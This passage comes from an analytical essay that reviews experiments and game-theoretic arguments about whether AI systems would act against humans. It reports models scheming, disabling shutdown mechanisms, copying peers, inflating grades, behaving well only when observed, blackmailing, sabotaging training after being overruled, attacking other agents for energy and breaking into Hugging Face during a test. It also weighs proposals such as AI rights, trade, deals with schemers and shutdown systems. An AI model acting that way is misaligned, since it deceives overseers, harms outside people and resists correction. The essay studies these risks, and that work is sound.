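Two more studies suggest that a goal written into the prompt causes much of the behaviour. Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that models schemed to preserve themselves mainly when the prompt stressed how important their original goal was. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the risk fell to almost nothing without such language, which businesses rarely use.

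*SchemeArena* (2026) measured how often models schemed, meaning they secretly pursued a goal against their users' wishes. Giving them an explicit long-term goal raised the rate sharply, to 74% for OpenAI's o1, 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 79% and 81% for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. This supports the threat argument's claim that having a long-term goal can lead an AI to act against people. But the experimenters supplied the goal, so the result doesn't show that models acquire such goals by themselves. *SchemeArena* warns that more goal-directed systems might infer a long-term goal from much weaker hints.

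### Competition for energy

Few experiments test the resource argument. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), language models controlled agents that moved around a grid and collected energy. Moving used two units of energy, staying still used one, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The agents received instructions explaining these rules, but no instruction to survive.

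In the harshest version, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no energy to collect anywhere.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was playing a game | Shared energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

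The last column is for the version without the sentence about a game. The smaller versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never attacked either. One agent apologised to its victim, explained that it needed energy to survive, and announced the attack.

The samples were small. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six runs per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six runs by default and in one of six when told about the game. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time even if the extra sentence had no effect.

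Masumori and Ikegami concluded that all the models showed some kind of survival instinct, probably picked up from human writing. Their second experiment fits this conclusion less well. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that anyone who entered the zone would soon die. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of runs, although it always fetched the treasure when the path was safe. But GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro had killed for energy in half its runs of the first experiment.

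The victims in this simulation were other AI agents, and the instructions listed killing as one of the available moves. Twenty units of energy keep a motionless agent going for about twenty steps, so an attacker could at best double its remaining time by taking another agent's energy. Such an attack resembles desperation more than the claim in premise 7 that an AI could always use more.

When energy was plentiful, agents run by GPT-4.1-mini mostly settled where they were once they had enough energy and had reached the limit on reproduction. Agents run by GPT-4o kept exploring. This difference bears more closely on that premise, because it shows that some current models stop when they have enough, at least on a small grid.

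### Protecting another model

An AI might also act against people to protect another AI. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models from American and Chinese companies. They asked each model to assess another model's work or manage the server that stored the other model, when doing the job honestly would lead to that model's shutdown. They gave no instructions about protecting the other model.

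All eight models sometimes protected the other model, which Potter and colleagues call the peer. They inflated its marks, disabled the mechanism that would shut it down, or copied it to another server. Some behaved honestly only when they thought people were watching. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of runs in which it had previously worked well with the peer. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected more openly. It refused the task, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal.

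The study also measured how often models protected themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of runs when it was alone, but in 31% when it had information about a peer. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would lose a partner if Flash were shut down. The prompts did not stress the importance of any goal, so Google DeepMind's explanation for earlier results doesn't apply to these. But the 1% rate is consistent with Google DeepMind's finding that models rarely protect themselves when nothing in the prompt encourages it.

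*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same general pattern. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. Potter's team also got different results when it retested the model, perhaps because Google had changed it.

The replication then replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. Models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, so solidarity among machines is an unlikely explanation. The models may have been reluctant to harm anyone they had worked with, or may have treated their AI peers like people.

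Whatever the reason, these actions were not all mistakes. In 99% of the runs in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it wrote in its reasoning that it was going against its instructions and gave a justification. Developers who use one AI to supervise another would have to allow for the supervisor disobeying them. If it won't report the other AI, humans are less able to stop a misaligned AI than premise 3 assumes.

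The replication also tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three stages of training. Its rates for four kinds of misbehaviour added up to 16.3% after the first stage and 15.1% after the last. Of these, the rate of secretly copying a model fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who tracked only the copying would have thought the problem was nearly solved. A developer who tracks only blackmail could make the same mistake, although one small model is weak evidence for this.

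### Chimpanzees, actors and missing controls

In 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares much of this work to an earlier scientific embarrassment, the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words.

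The psychologist Herbert Terrace had similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded all of Nim's conversations and analysed them statistically, he found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in research on scheming AIs: reliance on striking anecdotes, few control conditions, vague theories, and language that implied models had intentions. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

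They argued that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look alarming. If an experimenter tells a model to recommend one dessert, then says another is better, nobody worries when the model wavers between them. A model that wavers between "solve these problems" and "shut yourself down" may be doing the same thing, yet people describe it as resisting shutdown.

They objected that the blackmail test's story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal, put heavy pressure on the model and steered it towards unethical conduct. A language model can play many characters, and an actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not shown that he would be violent in real life. The test therefore shows that a model can produce a blackmail threat, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a model would do so in a situation that nobody had designed to elicit one.

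This is a good reason to distrust the rates, but not to dismiss the behaviour. If a company connected the same model to a real email account and the right circumstances arose, the threat would reach a real person even if the model was in some sense playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues also said that future systems might scheme, and that they wanted better experiments because the risk deserved to be taken seriously.

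Several later studies have the controls that were missing. Two of these controls are the version with the shutdown after the maths problems and the one with the human employee. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a third. A model is given performance figures for an AI system in use and a possible replacement, and has to say which is better in the role of the current system, the replacement, and a neutral adviser. The figures are the same each time, so they can't explain why a model would defend the current system only when playing that role.

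### Harm without a threat

AI agents have also caused harm outside simulations, for reasons that seem to have little to do with fear. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

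METR judged that the agents mainly seemed to want to understand how the test's scorer worked. If so, their motive was closer to the one in the resource argument than to the one in the threat argument, because they were not protecting themselves from anyone. They harmed an outside company in trying to get information that could help them succeed, much as energy or money could.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* reports that the agents also took unauthorised actions to help one another. Their behaviour in the laboratory could have been role-play, but the break-in affected a real company. The break-in involved an evaluation, though, and agents being tested may pursue a high score more single-mindedly than agents doing ordinary work.

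A smaller incident is closer to a case of an AI harming a person for getting in its way. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that a volunteer who maintains the charting software matplotlib rejected code submitted by an autonomous agent. The agent then published an article attacking him personally to make him change his mind. He had blocked the agent's work but had not threatened to shut it down.

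Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures in simulations. In one, a fictional team planned training that would remove some of a model's ability to examine its own internal states. The AI agent assigned to the project had objected, and the team had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing the agent, interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Nobody in the story threatened to replace the agent. It apparently acted because it disapproved of the experiment.

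Gemini remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly committed sabotage in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, so its stated suspicion made little difference in this small sample. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and it did so in one run. Most of the eleven sometimes intervened openly.

The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour and adjusted this one partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results can't be used to rank the models. Twenty runs are also too few to establish that a model is safe. By the statistical method Lynch and colleagues used, a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still do so up to 16% of the time. The researchers report that Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage recurred in other scenarios, including one in which an agent faced shutdown.

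### Disposition, motive and capability

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded the quality of 19 studies of dangerous behaviour in AI systems. It rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the behaviour. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and its choice of studies probably favours striking findings.

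The experiments show that some models will blackmail, deceive or sabotage people who are about to replace or overrule them, if someone builds a situation that invites it. The rate of such behaviour in one scenario can fall from 96% to zero between generations of models, so the disposition looks more like a result of training and instructions than an inevitable product of intelligence. Better evidence may be hard to get because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, researchers can't responsibly test the most dangerous behaviour under realistic conditions.

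The threat argument has the least support on motive. The strongest evidence for something like a wish to survive is that some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacements had the same goals. But some models accepted a wipe in every run once their instructions were clear, and Gemini 3 Pro almost never protected itself when alone. A half-finished task, loyalty to a colleague, disapproval of an experiment and curiosity about a scorer each explain some of the other cases better than fear of humans does. None of the experiments shows that a model had acquired a long-term goal of its own, so premise 1 remains largely untested.

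The evidence on capability has changed faster. Uuk and colleagues reviewed one study suggesting that AI systems could copy themselves without help and another suggesting that they couldn't. Anthropic now says its experiments suggest that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens. The Hugging Face attack showed that hundreds of agents can already work together to break into a real company. Blackmailing an executive or breaking into a company is still far from disempowering humanity.

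## What could make peace the better choice for an AI?

According to the test in an earlier section, an AI does better to attack if its chance of winning exceeds (1 − *q*)*C* + *qa*. Here *q* is the chance that humans attack first, *C* is the value of peace to the AI, and *a* is the value of what the AI would have left after a human attack. People who want the AI to choose peace can make peace more valuable to it, give it less reason to fear an attack, reduce what it expects to gain from fighting, or change the goal it uses to judge all of these.

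### Punishment, and a right not to be shut down

Laws against violence work mainly by threatening punishment. Salib and Goldstein think such threats would do little more to deter a misaligned AI, because under present law it already expects its owner to delete or retrain it, and a court could hardly threaten anything worse. The argument is weaker for an AI with better prospects. If the solar AI expected to run for another ten years, the threat of early deletion might stop it from falsifying its reports.

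Humans could instead promise never to delete an AI, switch it off permanently or change its goals without its consent. Its owner could still make it work all day on the owner's projects. Salib and Goldstein assign these payoffs when an AI has such a right, with the AI's payoff listed first.

| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
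| **AI obeys** | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

In the original game, an AI that stayed peaceful while humans attacked got nothing and the humans got 5000. The right transfers 1500 of that to the AI. An exploited AI now gets more by obeying than by attacking, so it obeys. Humans do better by exploiting it whatever it does. This peace depends on the exploitation continuing, because if humans became kinder and left the AI alone, it could gain 5000 by attacking them.

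Salib and Goldstein argue that the right is not robust, because a small change in the payoffs can destroy this equilibrium. The transfer has to give the AI more than 1000 and leave humans more than 3000, which is impossible if a lone attacker gets 3999 instead of 5000. But they consider only equilibria in which each side makes one definite choice. If the sides can randomise, the right doesn't always fail as soon as no such transfer is possible. With a transfer of 1001, there is also an equilibrium in which the AI attacks only 0.2% of the time. The right can still fail badly, since the AI attacks a third of the time if the transfer is 1500.

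Their other objection, that the promise is not credible, is harder to answer. Anything the right gives the AI is something humans could have had, so humans always gain by cutting the right back. They might honour the promise only until they could safely break it. If the AI expects that, it has the same reason to attack as before. The right also doesn't stop humans who expect the AI to grow stronger from attacking it before it does.

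### Trade as an alternative to war

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to bring tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm. The contracts would cover ordinary exchanges, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time that the AI can use as it likes. The solar AI might design cheaper panels for the company in return for the right to run one farm at full output. Salib and Goldstein don't have in mind a contract in which both sides promise not to fight, because if an AI broke it by destroying humanity, no court would be left to hear the case.

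At present the company could take the designs without paying and seize anything the AI earned elsewhere. Property rights would protect those earnings. Tort rights would stop people from setting the terms of a deal by threatening to destroy the AI. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese, because a debtor in prison could not repay them.

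The table shows the payoffs from a single sale, with the buyer's first.

| What happens | Without a contract | With an enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only the seller delivers | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Only the buyer pays | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| The seller delivers and the buyer pays | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, if there is no contract. Under a contract, a side that cheats has to pay damages and legal costs, so both do better by keeping their word.

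A successful attack is worth 5000 and a sale only 3, but the attack ends trade, while sales can be repeated. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5001. Salib and Goldstein therefore replace the original game with this one, again with the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5000 | over 5000, over 5000 |

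This is an assurance game, in which an AI does best to trade if it expects humans to keep trading, but still does best to attack if it expects them to attack.

The result depends on the odd assumption that an attacker ends with a total of 5000 whenever it attacks, as though it lost everything it had earned from trade. A real AI could keep those earnings. In their appendix, Salib and Goldstein work through a three-round version in which steady trade earns each side a total of 12 and a lone attack at any point brings the attacker's total to 10. If the AI could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, it would finish with 18 by attacking in the third. They do say that the longer game must have no fixed last round, which avoids this problem as long as the AI always expects enough future trade.

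They also ignore discounting, and say that including it would only mean that more sales were needed. That is wrong if trade might end. Suppose each sale has a chance *h* of being the last, perhaps because humans change the law or have nothing more to sell. The AI can then expect 1/*h* sales, worth 3/*h* in all, which beats the 5000 from conquest only if *h* is below 0.06%. If *h* is 0.1%, trade is worth just 3000. If each sale were worth 300 instead of 3, trade would beat conquest as long as *h* was below 6%. So the argument depends on how much each sale is worth compared with what the AI could seize, and both figures are assumptions.

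*From Conflict to Coexistence* extends the original game to an AI that is already part of the economy when it becomes dangerous. In one version, the AI manages supply chains and electricity grids while humans run the power stations. The paper guesses that the AI would get 3500 from peace and 4000 from attacking while humans stay peaceful, so the AI attacks whatever humans do. In another version, the AI relies on human workers to mine materials, maintain its machines and build new data centres. Peace is worth 4000 to it, a lone attack 3000 and mutual attack 500, so it should attack only if it thinks humans are more than 67% likely to attack. On these figures, some trade is not enough to keep the peace unless the AI also depends on people.

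Trade seems to reduce violence between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these people could expect to replace their trading partners with machines.

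### What would an hour of human work be worth?

Trade can keep the peace only while humans have something to sell. They could sell land, chips or power stations to the AI, but each only once. After that they would have to offer their work, and the AI might be better than people at every kind of work.

The theory of comparative advantage explains why an AI might hire humans even if it does every job better than they do. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a human can produce one design or make one repair. The AI gives up 10 designs for each repair it makes, while the human gives up only one. Both gain if the human does the repair in exchange for more than 1 but fewer than 10 designs. If the AI gives 4 designs for it, the human ends the hour with 4 designs instead of 1, and the AI has 6 more than if it had made the repair itself.

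But the human has saved the AI only six minutes, the time it would have needed for the repair. If the energy and land that support a person for an hour could run the AI for more than six minutes, the AI would get more done by taking those resources, even if the person worked for nothing. If the AI gives the person 4 designs in return, which take it 2.4 minutes to make, the limit falls to 3.6 minutes.

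Humanity uses about 2.4 kilowatts per person, for everything from heating to steelmaking. Under the six-minute rule, human work saves an AI more energy than that only if the AI draws more than 24 kilowatts, roughly the power of 35 H100 chips. If people work eight hours a day but need energy for all twenty-four, the threshold rises to about 70 kilowatts. A more efficient AI could do the same work with less power, and the workers would then use more energy than they saved.

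Salib and Goldstein argue that a more capable AI may have even more to gain from trade, because its time becomes more valuable. That is true if it improves only at the work it already does best. If it could make 1,000 designs an hour but still only 10 repairs, each repair done by a human would free it to make 100 designs, up from 10 before. But if it became ten times better at both tasks, an hour of human repair work would save it only 36 seconds, although the range of prices acceptable to both sides would stay the same.

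They accept that the theory doesn't guarantee people a living, which they think depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of energy would do best to take the world's power supply and let people starve. An AI short of chips might pay people to look after its servers, since people don't need AI chips to live. In their example, an AI trying to find as many prime numbers as possible would rather use its chips for mathematics than for steering repair robots, and it could pay its human mechanics with something easy for it to produce, such as a vaccine formula.

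A shortage of chips may not last, however. An AI with plenty of energy could build more chip factories until energy, land or cooling became scarce again. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might help develop fusion reactors, which would ease an energy shortage. But this would protect people only as long as the AI had no good use for the extra power.

Trade is least likely to save people if they have to buy the Earth's sunlight, which comes to about 22 megawatts per person. By the six-minute rule, an hour of human work would be worth that much only to an AI that used more than 220 megawatts to make its 10 repairs. So Yudkowsky's doubt that people could get their sunlight through trade is compatible with the theory of comparative advantage. The theory shows that two parties can gain from trade if both keep what they have, but not that the stronger one would gain more from trading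 than from taking.

### Could rights make an AI more dangerous?

An AI with money could buy computers, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein call this a serious concern but think rights would increase the danger only if a moderately powerful AI used them to become overwhelmingly powerful. Humans would then be sure to lose a war they might have won if they hadn't postponed it.

They also argue that rights can't make war more likely, since war is practically certain without rights in their model. But that follows from modeling the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI would have kept the peace anyway, giving it rights can cause a war. In an earlier example, an AI that had a 60% chance of winning and saw a 20% risk of a human attack held back, because waiting was worth 0.66 to it. If trade raises the value of peace from 0.8 to 0.85, waiting is worth 0.70. But if the AI's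 earnings also raise its chance of winning to 75%, it does better by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI with property has something to lose, so court fines could deter it. The law could forbid it to invest in weapons and political influence, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight. It might also have to keep records of how it used its computers and give regulators copies of itself. Salib and Goldstein would base the fines on how much a violation could help the AI escape control, because by the time it did any harm it might be too late to fine it.

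They would refuse AIs some rights that humans have. A right to self-improvement could upset the balance of power, and a right to privacy could let AIs hide new abilities. A right to reproduce could let an AI outnumber humans by copying itself. They take no firm view on the right to vote, because foreign companies and many immigrants already have secure contracts and property without being able to vote.

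These limits make the proposal safer but less attractive to the AI. An AI that would achieve far more by improving itself might prefer to break the rules, and regulators could easily miss the worst violation, a secret training run.

### Making an attack less frightening

Salib and Goldstein think humans should grant the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to demand them. Humans would give up profits by paying an AI they could command, so granting the rights early would be a believable sign that they mean to cooperate. But Salib and Goldstein also reassure readers that humans could take the rights away if AIs did something terrible. An AI can also realize this, and its own rights might depend on the conduct of AIs it had never dealt with.

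Developers can also make shutdown less final. On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of its retired models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives safety as one reason. In tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.

According to *On model weight preservation*, the promise covers every model that Anthropic has publicly released or uses heavily itself, and lasts at least as long as the company exists. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, adds that when Anthropic retires a model, it will write a report that includes an interview with the model. The post says these steps go beyond anything its author has seen from other AI companies.

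Anthropic has since put the policy into practice with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes this as the company's first retirement to follow the full process. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's page for software developers, repeats the promise and says the company hopes to make old models publicly available again at some point. Anthropic is still retiring models in the meantime, and on 30 September 2026 it gave notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November.

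Storing a model's weights costs little compared with running it, so a promise to preserve them is easier to believe than a promise of computing time. But preservation may also be worth little to the AI. The solar AI produces no electricity while its weights are in storage. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that someone will run it again, which would be worth 0.5 to it. Preservation then raises the expected value of its outcome after a human attack from 0.1 to 0.15. With peace worth 0.8 and a 60% chance of winning if it attacked, it would attack if it put the chance of a human attack above 31%, compared with 29% without preservation. Preservation would matter far more to an AI that valued survival for its own sake.

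### Paying an AI to admit that it is misaligned

A misaligned AI that is too weak to fight may hide its goals and secretly work against its makers. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed paying such AIs to reveal themselves and cooperate. The proposal opens with an imaginary AI company in March 2028. Its current model has automated software engineering, a more capable one is on the way, and the safety team can't tell whether the current model is plotting against it. A deal could give the team evidence and help before the more dangerous model arrives.

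Shlegeris says in *Linkpost* (2025), a summary of the proposal, that an AI strong enough to take over probably wouldn't accept such a deal. A weaker one might have no better option. Suppose it has a 5% chance of escaping and achieving everything it wants, and otherwise the company will retrain it and it will achieve nothing. If the company offers it a tenth of what it wants, it should accept as long as it thinks the company is more than 50% likely to keep its promise. If its chance of escaping were 1%, that threshold would fall to 10%. If its chance were 20%, it should refuse even if it were certain the company would keep its promise.

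Giving an AI a tenth of what it wants could take a solar farm or a billion galaxies, depending on the AI. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* argued that humanity would have to give up only a tiny share of its future resources to reach deals with AIs whose wants are limited, or for whom extra resources quickly lose their value. The commenter thought this made a very strong case for offering deals, even if nobody knew whether a given AI had such wants.

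Rewarding confessions could also produce false ones, because a harmless model might claim to be misaligned to collect the payment. Another comment on the proposal suggests paying something for an admission and more for convincing evidence. Considering the offer would also be risky for an AI, since its makers might read its reasoning and learn that it had something to confess, so a commenter suggested letting it think the deal over somewhere demonstrably private.

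The main difficulty is getting the AI to believe the promise. Once the AI has confessed, the company has what it wanted and could save money by retraining the AI without paying it. The AI has no right to sue. Companies also test models with made-up emails and staged shutdowns, so a sincere offer could look like another test.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, which builds on Stastny and colleagues and on Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), recommends deals that both sides can see completed soon over ones that rely on long-term promises by humans. The power company could run one farm the way the solar AI wants for a month, in return for a first piece of information, and then extend the deal. Either side could gain only a month's worth by cheating. This approach suits an AI that wants something a company can deliver quickly, but not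 one whose goal lies a thousand years away, unless something it received now would help with that goal.

Humans would also need a reason to trust the AI. DiGiovanni suggests that tools for interpreting a model's inner workings might one day let others verify its commitments. Until then, developers would have to check the information an AI gave them before relying on it.

### Making victory less likely or less valuable

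Even an unreliable way of shutting AIs down could change whether an AI attacks. In the same example, an AI with a 60% chance of winning would attack if it thought humans were more than 29% likely to attack. If humans built a shutdown system that stopped the AI in half of the cases where it would otherwise have won, its chance of winning would fall to 30% and the threshold would rise to 71%. The system would also make a human attack more dangerous to the AI, but even if such an attack left it with nothing, the threshold would be 63%. The system would help less if it also made humans more willing to attack.

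Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could also make victory less valuable to an AI by setting up a system that would cripple production of advanced AI chips if the AI tried to take over. This might harm the AI badly but be only a modest setback for people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. But a false alarm could destroy an expensive industry for nothing, and an AI planning an attack would try to disable the system first.

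Goldstein proposes measuring AI abilities better, especially those that would matter in a war, and practising such conflicts in war games. He also wants more research on how AI systems reach their decisions, and suggests designing them to analyse evidence as humans do. If both sides could predict more accurately who would win, they would be less likely to make demands that no bargain could satisfy. Better measurement makes agreement easier, but the terms may not be good for humans, because an AI could learn that it is stronger than it had thought.

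He would also limit how fast AI abilities grow and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. In the earlier example with three rounds, humans attacked at once because their chance of winning was about to fall from 60% to 20%. If a cap on the AI's growth kept their chance above 27.5%, the best peace on offer would be worth more to them than war. So a cap could avert a preventive war without holding the AI at its present level. But every AI developer would have to respect the cap, and an AI strong enough to bargain might refuse it for the same reason it would refuse an off switch.

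Goldstein also has ideas for making it harder for AIs to join forces. In an example he borrows from Schelling, a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. AIs with very different designs might have similar trouble working together against humans. AIs strongly loyal to the country they served might also be less inclined to form their own government.

Goldstein also wants any war between humans and AIs to have natural limits. Humans could separate civilian AIs from military ones, or give AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so that both sides had borders and something to lose. In 1955 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that enemies publish price lists for attacks on cities. Goldstein's version would match each human city with a particular group of computers. Such a list might restrain an AI that needed those computers, but it would do little to restrain one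 with copies everywhere.

His most ambitious suggestion is to bring AIs into democratic politics, as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own, because democracies almost never go to war with one another. This record probably would not extend to voters who can copy themselves. If AI citizens could multiply freely, they might win every election, and if the law stopped them, they might see the system as rigged.

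### Changing what the AI wants

Developers could try to build AIs whose goals take few resources to satisfy. If the solar AI wanted only a fixed amount of electricity each year, a peaceful agreement could give it nearly everything it wanted. Suppose it values winning a conflict at 1, losing at 0, and an agreement that humans keep at 0.95. If it is 90% sure that humans will keep the agreement, and would get nothing if they broke it, the agreement is worth 0.855 to it. It would then attack only if its chance of winning were above 85.5%. It might still want to make its supply more secure, but humans could offer it good terms without giving up much.

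Another approach is to build an AI that doesn't mind being shut down. It would value a shutdown as much as peace, so *a* would equal *C* and the chance of a human attack would no longer affect the test. If peace were worth 0.8 to it, an AI with a 60% chance of winning would not attack even if it were certain that humans were about to shut it down.

But the same AI would attack if its chance of winning were 90%, because it could still gain by taking people's resources. Not minding shutdown therefore removes its reason to attack in self-defense, but not its reason to attack for resources. To have neither reason, the AI would also need a goal that more resources would do little to advance.

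Getting the indifference exactly right would be hard. Designers might credit the solar AI with the electricity it would have produced if nobody had switched it off, but too small a credit would leave it with a reason to resist, and too large a credit would give it a reason to provoke the engineers into shutting it down. Even a perfectly indifferent AI would have no reason of its own to keep its off switch working or to build one into its successors.

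The robot in the off-switch game had a reason to leave its switch alone because it cared about what humans wanted but was unsure what that was. All of these designs require developers to choose an AI's goals precisely. If they could do that reliably, they could also give it goals that humans shared. But limited wants that are easy to satisfy may be easier to give an AI than human values, since an AI with such wants could be wrong about almost everything people care about and still have little to gain from a war.

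### If the AI would almost certainly win

Salib and Goldstein concede that giving rights to the first AI considered for them would make no difference if that AI were overwhelmingly powerful. They say it could ignore the damage from a war only if it could win so quickly and with so few losses that humans had no time even to destroy what it wanted.

| Proposal | Would it still work? |
|---|---|
| Punishment | No. Nobody could carry it out. |
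| Contract, property and tort rights | Only if human work were worth more to the AI than what people need to live. |
| Preserving retired models | No. The AI could look after its own copies. |
| Payment for confessing | Probably not. The AI could take more than humans could offer. |
| Shutdown systems and threats to destroy chip production | No, if the AI could disable them or act before anyone used them. |
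| Measuring and capping abilities | Not once the AI existed, though a cap might have prevented it from becoming so strong. |
| Indifference to shutdown | No. The AI would have little reason to fear shutdown anyway. |
| Goals that are cheap to satisfy | Possibly, if the AI had what it wanted and did not keep trying to make it more secure. |

An AI might also accept one of these bargains while it was weak and later become overwhelmingly powerful. Trade and payments would have kept the peace while humans could still win a war, but once the AI could take what it wanted, it would have no reason to continue the arrangement unless doing so served its own goals. Humans who rely on such bargains therefore also need a way to limit the AI's growth, or need to use the time they gain to learn how to give AIs goals that would still favour peace when humans can no longer enforce it.
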